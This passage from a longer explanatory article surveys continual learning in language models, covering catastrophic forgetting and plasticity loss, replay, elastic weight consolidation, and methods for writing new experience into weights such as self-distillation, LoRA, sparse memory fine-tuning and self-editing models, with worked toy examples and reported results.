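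Examples can convey some of what rules leave out. The harness could save fifty cuts that the editor accepted and fifty that she rejected, and the model could compare a new pause with them in its context. Epoch AI suggests that a model could also use idle time to work through recent experience and form connections, or that the system could store what it learned as a cache of trained vectors, which can hold more than a written summary. *The Memory Problem* describes a similar method, Latent Context Compilation, which trains a small temporary module to condense a long context into one-sixteenth as many "buffer tokens", then discards the module and supplies the tokens to the unchanged model. The article reports that this preserved fine details, whereas two methods that put the context into weights damaged the model's general abilities.

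With such vectors, memory would no longer be limited to what a model can express in words. But a person could not read or correct them as the editor can correct a sentence in a file, and a new model with different internal representations could not use them directly. The system would also have to run a training process on each new batch of experience, which is much of what the advocates of context and notes had hoped to avoid.

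## Why training on new material damages old abilities

Updating a model's weights risks catastrophic forgetting, which gives people who favour notes and long contexts a good reason to avoid it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* recounts that it also cast doubt on neural networks as models of the mind, because people learn things in sequence throughout their lives.

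### A model with two weights

Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear model with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 solves task A, which has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3, but the model predicts 1. Gradient descent on task B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero and w₂ has no effect on the error. The model now gets B right but predicts 4 on A, because training on B adjusted w₁ using only the error on B.

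The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. One training step on B has this effect:

change in A's prediction = step size × B's shortfall × (x_A · x_B)

Here x_A · x_B = 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If B's input were (1, −1), the product would be 0, and the model could learn B without changing its answer on A.

Even with the original inputs, the model can do both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 on A and 3 on B. Training on both together reaches those weights. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the weights to (2, 1), which makes the prediction for A too high by 1 and the prediction for B too low by 1. In the second step, the two errors cancel for w₁, but A's error lowers w₂ to 0.5. Further steps approach (3, −1). Training on B alone can't reach those weights because it never changes w₂.

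### Replay

Replay stores old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data would have to grow with every task. Christopher Kanan took the opposite view at the October 2025 seminar, arguing that "storage is cheap, data is abundant, compute is precious", according to the report by Kanan and colleagues.

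Mixing a small amount of old data into the new can greatly reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that forgetting fell when original training text made up 1% of the fine-tuning mixture. Tinne Tuytelaars told the seminar that networks forget first what they learned slowest, and that choosing which old examples to store on that basis can reduce forgetting.

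Someone who adapts another company's model often can't access its original training data. In that case, the model can generate training material itself, an approach that *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) calls self-generated replay.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed protecting old abilities without going back to old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how much each weight matters to task A, then penalises changes to the important ones during training on task B:

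L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is that weight's importance, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

The method computes Fᵢ by measuring how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the log-probability of the correct output (the gradient), squaring that value and averaging it over examples from task A. This takes little data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

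EWC works well when tasks rely on different weights. Suppose task A had the input (0, 1) and the target 1, and task B had the input (1, 1) and the target 3. Starting from (1, 1), plain training on B would raise both weights to 1.5, and the model would get A wrong. EWC would give w₁ an importance of zero, so w₁ could rise to 2 while w₂ stayed at 1, and the model would get both tasks right.

The original example is harder. Both of A's inputs are 1, so both weights have the same importance. That importance is 1 if A's targets vary around 2 with a variance of 1. With λ = 1, EWC minimises

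½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (2, 1), where the model predicts 3 on A and 2 on B, so it is off by 1 on each. Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other. With λ = 3, for example, the errors are 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B.

EWC misses (3, −1) because it penalises any change to w₂, although A depends only on the sum of the weights. The complete measure of importance is the Fisher information matrix, which also records how pairs of weights act together. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) sets out both this matrix and the simpler version that EWC uses, which keeps only the entries on its diagonal. In the example, all four entries of the full matrix are 1, and the penalty becomes

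(λ/2)[(w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)]²

Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) changes the weights by +2 and −2. These changes add up to zero, so the penalty using the full matrix is zero, while EWC's penalty is 4λ. But the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 5 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 70 billion weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected the approximation to be good enough, because a large network has many solutions to each task and one of them probably lies close to the old weights. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then shuffled the pixels in a new way for each further task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally left little capacity for new ones. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

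They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to one point for human-level play. The total stayed below one point with plain training, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. The EWC agents also had a few weights reserved for each game and replayed recent experience from it, so EWC was not their only safeguard against forgetting.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

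Brains appear to use something like replay. The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995, describes two brain regions that learn at different speeds. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite the others. The neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an artificial network in training. The hippocampus can hold an experience while the neocortex learns it, interleaved with other experiences.

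EWC is based on a different biological model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which some of the connections between a mouse's neurons grew larger when it learned a skill. These connections stayed enlarged through later learning, and the mouse lost the skill when researchers selectively erased them.

A language model's context and notes resemble the hippocampus because they can record something after a single exposure, but normally no process transfers their contents to the weights. The seminar's participants called such a transfer a promising research direction. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen doubts that two separate systems accurately describe the brain. Connections between neurons change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory of events also works over both short and long periods. He suggests that the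 sharp boundary between a model's context and its weights may itself be part of the problem.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired 1,000 of its classes to create up to half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on 1,200 images for each task and tested it on 200 others before moving on to the next. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

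The networks reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about six million weight updates, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

In another experiment, the network started with five classes of pictures and received five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't explain this gap, because the network kept training on the old classes.

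The effect was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk, and its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed.

Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become redundant. Training starts with random weights, which give the units a variety of responses, but long training uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by adding four steps to ordinary training:

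1. It estimates each unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
2. It selects the least useful units, ignoring any that are too new to judge.
3. It gives each selected unit new random incoming weights.
4. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

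In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 steps. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 classes. On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation, a much simpler method that pulls all weights towards zero, also worked. It let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They also noted that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. Lampinen thinks common techniques such as normalisation, which keeps the signals in a network within a steady range, can substantially reduce plasticity loss, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made it worse in their tests. Their results suggest a risk in very long training, but don't show how many updates a large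 language model could take before losing plasticity.

### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with his combination of learned step sizes and new random units.

The model with two weights shows why he needs both. Training on B gives w₂ a gradient of zero, so no step size can make it move. If w₁ has a tiny step size, the model keeps A but fails to learn B. If it has a normal one, the model learns B and loses A. Now add a unit that computes x₁ − x₂, with an outgoing weight v that starts at zero. The unit outputs 0 for A and 1 for B. If w₁ barely moves and v has a large step size, training on B raises v to 2, and the model predicts

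A: 1 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 2

B: 1 + 0 + 2 × 1 = 3

This is the joint solution, reached without replaying A. The difficulty is finding a suitable unit by random search and learning the right step sizes in advance. Many units in a large network might be suitable, but the published tests of continual backpropagation don't yet show that it prevents forgetting. The ImageNet experiment never returned to earlier tasks, and the 100-class experiment kept training on the old classes. Sutton said he hoped to combine the two parts in the next couple of years.

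### The case that forgetting was the wrong focus

Lampinen thinks researchers spent too long on forgetting because they studied small networks trained on many unrelated tasks. Language models are trained in stages on very different material, and he argues that this would not work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the previous one.

Lampinen credits scale and pretraining for much of the improvement. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less, which corresponds to a smaller x_A · x_B in the example. Pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with model size. He accepts that large models still forget somewhat, but he thinks their failure to build on what they have learned is a bigger problem.

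Like Kanan, Antonio Carta questioned the field's focus on forgetting at the seminar. In his talk, "The Myth of Catastrophic Forgetting", he argued that the limitations of standard test setups had shaped the methods researchers developed.

Lampinen's argument from training pipelines shows that developers can manage forgetting when they choose the data, mix in old material and check the results. A model that learned from whatever its users gave it would have fewer of these protections. Joost van de Weijer told the seminar that even very small updates to image generators caused catastrophic forgetting, which could affect anything the model had learned.

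Lampinen also cites evidence that knowledge often survives inside a network after its answers get worse, and that retraining the output layers can recover it. Gido van de Ven objected at the seminar that this depends on what the loss is compared with. If training on a task raises the quality of a network's internal representations from 60 to 65, and later training lowers it to 61, the 4-point drop erases four-fifths of the gain. He found that when forgetting is measured as a share of what was gained, it tends to be as catastrophic inside networks as in their answers, and that it slows the accumulation of knowledge.

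Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found evidence for both positions. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output but could still interpret them in context. Their internal representations of those rules began to deteriorate only after many times more training.

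A consistent gradient suppressed the old outputs, while random variation between training batches gradually degraded the representations. A learning rate ten times lower would therefore delay the suppression about tenfold and the degradation about a hundredfold.

The same pattern appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. In fewer than 100 steps, the model almost stopped writing French, but a little French training at that stage restored the language immediately. After longer fine-tuning, relearning French became much harder. Larger code models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, showed the same pattern only in limited cases.

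This suggests that an occasional short update would mostly do reversible damage, while years of daily updates could cause lasting losses. Measures against one problem can worsen the other. Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity by pulling weights towards zero, but Luo and colleagues found that this could make the old representations disappear sooner. Pulling weights towards their pretrained values protected the representations.

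### How much large models forget

An average score can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 78 afterwards. It may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 8 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the 10, then subtract the number that lucky guesses would explain:

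forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With k = 4 answer options, this is 0.20/3 × 0.22, or about 1.5%, which leaves 8.5% as real forgetting. They applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Starting model | Further training | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct |
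|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Following instructions | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Following instructions | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Following instructions | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reasoning (QwQ) | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Mathematics | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
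| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Instructions and mathematical reasoning | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |

Harmon and colleagues concluded that widely used training methods cause far less forgetting than the continual learning literature suggests. After instruction training, the smaller Qwen2.5 model still lost about a sixth of the answers it had known, and the larger one lost about a tenth. Narrow mathematical training did much more harm, with a loss of over 40% in the last row of the table.

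Some of these answers may still be in the weights. The model in the last row often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code seemed to forget a great deal under one style of prompt and much less when the prompt included worked examples. But the remaining knowledge is of little use to an editor whose assistant no longer follows instructions.

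Forgetting is worse when a model is trained on one narrow dataset with no protection against it. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on science questions for five passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their scores on earlier abilities by 30 to 40 points at every size. Models trained with a method that restricted how their weights could change kept more of their earlier abilities and learned the new task about as well or better.

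Part of the damage may be in a language model's output embeddings, the vectors in its last layer, one per token, that it uses to score each token as the next one. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models during training and traced forgetting mainly to the embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights. The eighth was unstable. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so this kind of damage is easier to prevent than to undo.

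Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that small models could lose up to 80% of their progress from pretraining, while larger ones kept more. Similarly, in robotics, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports near-zero forgetting in a large model, even without pretraining, but more forgetting in smaller versions. However, *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most of the abilities it measured. The training method, the data and the ability in question mattered more. The publication Transformer says that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the first small networks, and may be worse in larger ones.

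Differences in training data probably explain much of this disagreement. Developers usually train on broad mixtures, and their models lose relatively little. An assistant that learned from one magazine's transcripts would train on a narrow set of similar examples, which is much closer to the conditions in which models lost 30 to 40 points. Its developer could mix in some of the original training text to limit the loss, but the magazine usually couldn't.

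## Methods for writing new experience into the weights

Researchers have tried several ways to teach a model new things by changing its weights while limiting the damage to what it has already learned. Some methods train the model on answers it generated, some change only a few weights, and some train the model on its own rewrites of the new material. Others update the weights while the model processes its input, but many of these discard the update afterwards.

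### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that someone else has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much each method damages a model's earlier abilities. The two losses are

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)], with y taken from the supplied answers

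L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y written by the model

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x, E is an average, and A is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt.

The researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, one task per run. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. Because cautious training forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each reach. As the new skill improved, scores on earlier abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small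 gains came with large losses.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives them probabilities of 40% and 10%, with the other 50% on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and scale up the correct ones to 80% and 20%, a divergence from the original of log 2, or about 0.7. If the supplied examples all use the second answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes it to 100%, a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Both models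 are always right, but the fine-tuned one has moved more than three times as far from the original.

They tested the explanation on a small network that could recognise both clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. The divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The distance the weights moved accounted for only 34 to 58%, even when weighted by importance as in EWC. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

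How much a model forgets depends on whether it was already fairly likely to give the training answers, not on whether the training uses reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. In another test, fine-tuning a language model only on correct answers it had just written worked about as well as full reinforcement learning.

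Each experiment taught a single new task, and the researchers do not know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. They also can't yet explain why a larger shift on the new task harms unrelated abilities. A more practical obstacle for the editor is that her remark about hesitations comes with no score.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

A demonstration can take the place of a score. A model that sees a worked example in its context usually does better, and self-distillation trains it to do as well without the example. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. It uses the model in two roles:

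1. The "student" receives a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. The "teacher" receives the same prompt together with a demonstration c. It computes the probabilities it would give to each possible next token at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, as a moving average.

The loss is the divergence between the two:

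L(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)) = E[log(π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c))]

where the average is over answers that the student writes. Suppose the student reaches an "um" and gives a probability of 20% to keeping it and 80% to cutting it. The teacher has one of the editor's finished transcripts in its context and gives 90% and 10%. At this point the loss is

0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36

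It is zero when the student matches the teacher. The researchers got better results by swapping the student and teacher in the formula.

The method only works if the demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On questions about software tools, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights got 42% right alone and 100% right with a demonstration. Each demonstration was an expert's answer to the same question, so copying may explain some of the improvement. But the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid, which suggests it did not merely copy the answers. The teacher's answers were also closer to the original model's than those of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, with a divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. By the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, this should mean less forgetting.

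In the main test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on tool use, science and medicine in turn. With SDFT, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill began to decline when training moved to the next.

The model also learned new facts through SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on 2025 natural disasters, which the model could not have seen in training. They asked the model direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

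| Method | Direct questions, all details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in context, no training | 91 | 100 |

The indirect questions resemble the tests in which Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models missed simple inferences. SDFT removed most of that gap, probably because the student learns from a teacher that can draw such inferences with the article in its context.

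SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from context, which is weaker in small models. On the science task, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. Training needs about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. The model still forgets some of what it knew, and the researchers could not use the method to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step.

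They leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work. That includes an editor's passing remark, although a finished transcript might serve as a demonstration.

*iSDFT* (September 2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the full target, which favours plasticity over stability. Its method lets developers choose a target that takes less from the teacher. A test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* suggests that the choice of teacher matters too. That paper's variant of SDFT, which uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, was the only one of eight methods to finish a sequence of three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level. But distillation methods struggled to replace outdated facts, as one might expect when the teacher still gives the outdated answers.

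### Self-distillation from feedback

Often there is no demonstration to learn from, but there is feedback on what went wrong. Standard reinforcement learning makes little use of this feedback. GRPO, a widely used method and the reinforcement learning baseline in *RL's Razor*, samples several answers to each question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If one answer in four is correct, it scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25, and every token in an answer gets the same score. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

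Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the text of the feedback instead. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer y to a question x.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt succeeded, the method can use it as feedback too.
3. The same model, now with f in its context, recomputes the probability of every token in the original answer.
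4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

L(θ) = Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎))

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and the method holds the second set of probabilities fixed during each update. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers up to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 90% to 5%, that token's score is log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9. Most other tokens score close to zero, so the update concentrates on the mistake.

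On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, a level SDPO reached with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO also caused slightly less forgetting. The model's average on tests of other abilities fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO, though its creative writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO.

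The experiments also show that self-training can be unstable. When the teacher always used the student's newest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with a teacher whose weights could move only slightly from their starting point. A model that learned from its own judgements for months would probably also need a teacher held at or near its starting weights.

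Like SDFT, SDPO needs a model that learns well from context. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Hübotter and colleagues tested forgetting after training on one task, not a series. In the three-task sequence from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an adapted version of SDPO finished above its starting level in finance and biology but below it in tool use. The editor's remark is the right form of feedback, but she comments only once, while automatic tests in the programming experiments provided feedback on many attempts.

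### Low-rank adapters

Self-distillation changes what the model trains on, but any weight may still move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

If the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training proceeds in three steps:

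1. Freeze W and set B to zero, so the model starts out unchanged.
2. Train only A and B on the new material.
3. Store A and B as a separate file, called an adapter, or add BA to W permanently.

*ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on three general benchmarks. The paper also notes that removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. But removal also erases what the model learned through the adapter, and while the adapter is active, it can change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the new material.

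A developer could keep a separate adapter for each customer or task, so that new lessons would not overwrite old ones. The developer would then need a way to choose the right adapter, and lessons in one would not help with work that used another. If the developer instead trained a single adapter on a long series of lessons, new lessons would again overwrite old ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this forgetting when they tested an alternative that changes far fewer weights for each lesson.

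### Sparse memory fine-tuning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues started with a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a "memory layer" replaced one of the feed-forward networks. This layer holds a million slots, each with a key and a value. The model looks up slots much as attention looks up earlier tokens, but the keys and values are weights that training can change. For each token, the model does four lookups and uses only 32 slots in each, so different facts can occupy largely different slots.

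Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some slots do general work such as predicting grammar. Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to avoid these:

1. It runs the new material through the model and counts how often each slot comes up.
2. It compares the counts with those from 1,000 batches of ordinary training text.
3. It updates only the values in the slots that are most specific to the new material, usually 500 for a single fact.

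The score for slot i comes from a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot i's share of lookups) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of ordinary batches, and nᵢ is the number of those that used slot i. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of lookups on a new fact, but 999 of 1,000 ordinary batches used the first slot and only 9 used the second. The first scores about 0.00001 and the second about 0.046, so the method would update only the second.

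In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. The researchers then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions that it had not trained on. After the model had learned the new facts, its score on them had fallen by

- 89% with full fine-tuning
- 71% with LoRA
- 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

A second experiment used 1,824 Wikipedia passages, again one at a time. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but full fine-tuning and LoRA caused much more forgetting than the third method.

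The choice of optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into updates, explains only part of the sparse method's advantage. Each method used the optimizer that suited it best, and the sparse method used a simpler one than the others. Running the other methods with the simpler optimizer reduced their forgetting, but they also learned less. Full fine-tuning, for example, could score 0.65 on the new facts, but its score on NaturalQuestions then fell to 0.01. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the facts. When all three methods used the more complex optimizer, the sparse method still forgot the least.

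A magazine could use this method without the model's original training data, because the model's developer can supply the slot counts. The model would need a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models. A larger limitation is the narrow range of things the method has been used to teach. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval from external memory is the natural solution for facts, and say the next step is to try larger models and harder tasks, such as coding. A fact seems to occupy about 100 to 500 slots, but nobody knows whether a skill such as editing could be kept as separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

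Limiting how far each weight can move does not by itself prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (August 2026) keeps each weight within a small range so that the file containing the model never has to change. After five more updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had recalled from its first task. With replay, in which half of each later task's training material came from earlier tasks, it retained 84.8%. But replay left each new task only half of the training budget, and the model's average over all six tasks was 31.0%, about half of what it could reach by training on everything together.

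### Using context to direct the update

Sparse memory fine-tuning selects which weights to change by counting lookups. In a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan suggests that in-context learning could help direct the changes. A model that can identify its task from context could limit its updates to the weights that matter for that task.

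The earlier model with two weights began at (1, 1), and training on task B raised its prediction for task A from 2 to 4. Adding two inputs that indicate the task, with weights that start at zero, reduces this interference. The input for task A becomes (1, 1, 1, 0) and the input for task B becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). Training on B now splits the correction between the first and fourth weights, so the prediction for A rises only to 3. If the signal for B is three times as strong, (1, 0, 0, 3), the prediction for A rises only to 2.2, while B still reaches its target of 3.

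Chan says that she and her colleagues have new results from testing the hypothesis, and they claim in the title that in-context learning can reduce forgetting. The claim is hard to assess because the abstract gives no model size, number of tasks or measured effect. In Chan's approach the context would reduce interference between tasks, whereas in SDFT it supplies better training targets. A system could in principle use both.

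*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a related result on a very small problem, a series of handwritten-digit tasks. Methods with no signal about the current task, including EWC, all forgot substantially, while methods that used such a signal to set their weights forgot nothing. A deployed assistant would have to work out the current task for itself, which is difficult when tasks overlap, as editing a transcript and writing subtitles do.

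### Models that write their own training material

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better when a model first writes out the consequences of new material. Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), a method from Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains the model to do this well. The text that the model writes for its own training is called a self-edit. SEAL has an inner loop that learns from a passage and an outer loop that improves the self-edits:

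1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of the passage's implications.
2. For each self-edit, the method fine-tunes a separate LoRA adapter on it.
3. Each updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers.

A self-edit SE turns the weights θ into θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), and the reward depends on how well the model performs with weights θ′. The researchers tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, but found them unstable, so they fine-tuned on the successful self-edits instead.

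"Self-Adapting Language Models" tested SEAL on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights, using passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The model was trained in two rounds of 50 passages. The table gives its accuracy on questions about new passages when the passages were not in the prompt.

| Training material | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
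| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. After practice, its own notes were slightly more useful than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and the advantage was bigger with 200 passages. The model was therefore learning to prepare material for itself, which is closer than just storing facts to what Patel and Byrnes want from a learner.

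In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights generated self-edits for its own training on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each self-edit set the learning rate and ways of varying the examples, such as rotating them. The test used eight puzzles with five self-edits for each. After practice, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with a configuration designed by people.

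These results mostly measure one update at a time. When the researchers applied self-edits for a series of passages to the same model, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They had not trained the model to preserve old knowledge, and they suggest changing the reward to penalise forgetting.

Training SEAL to write better self-edits is slow, because testing each one means fine-tuning and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. For 50 passages with five self-edits each, a round takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another. The tests also depend on questions with known answers, which came with the passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Until that works, SEAL has no way to test an update based on material that comes without such questions, such as an editor's remark.

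*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, observes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, such as one that collects new data or rewrites the harness. In both papers, however, self-edits only supply training data and settings to an update procedure that people designed.

### Weights that change while the model reads

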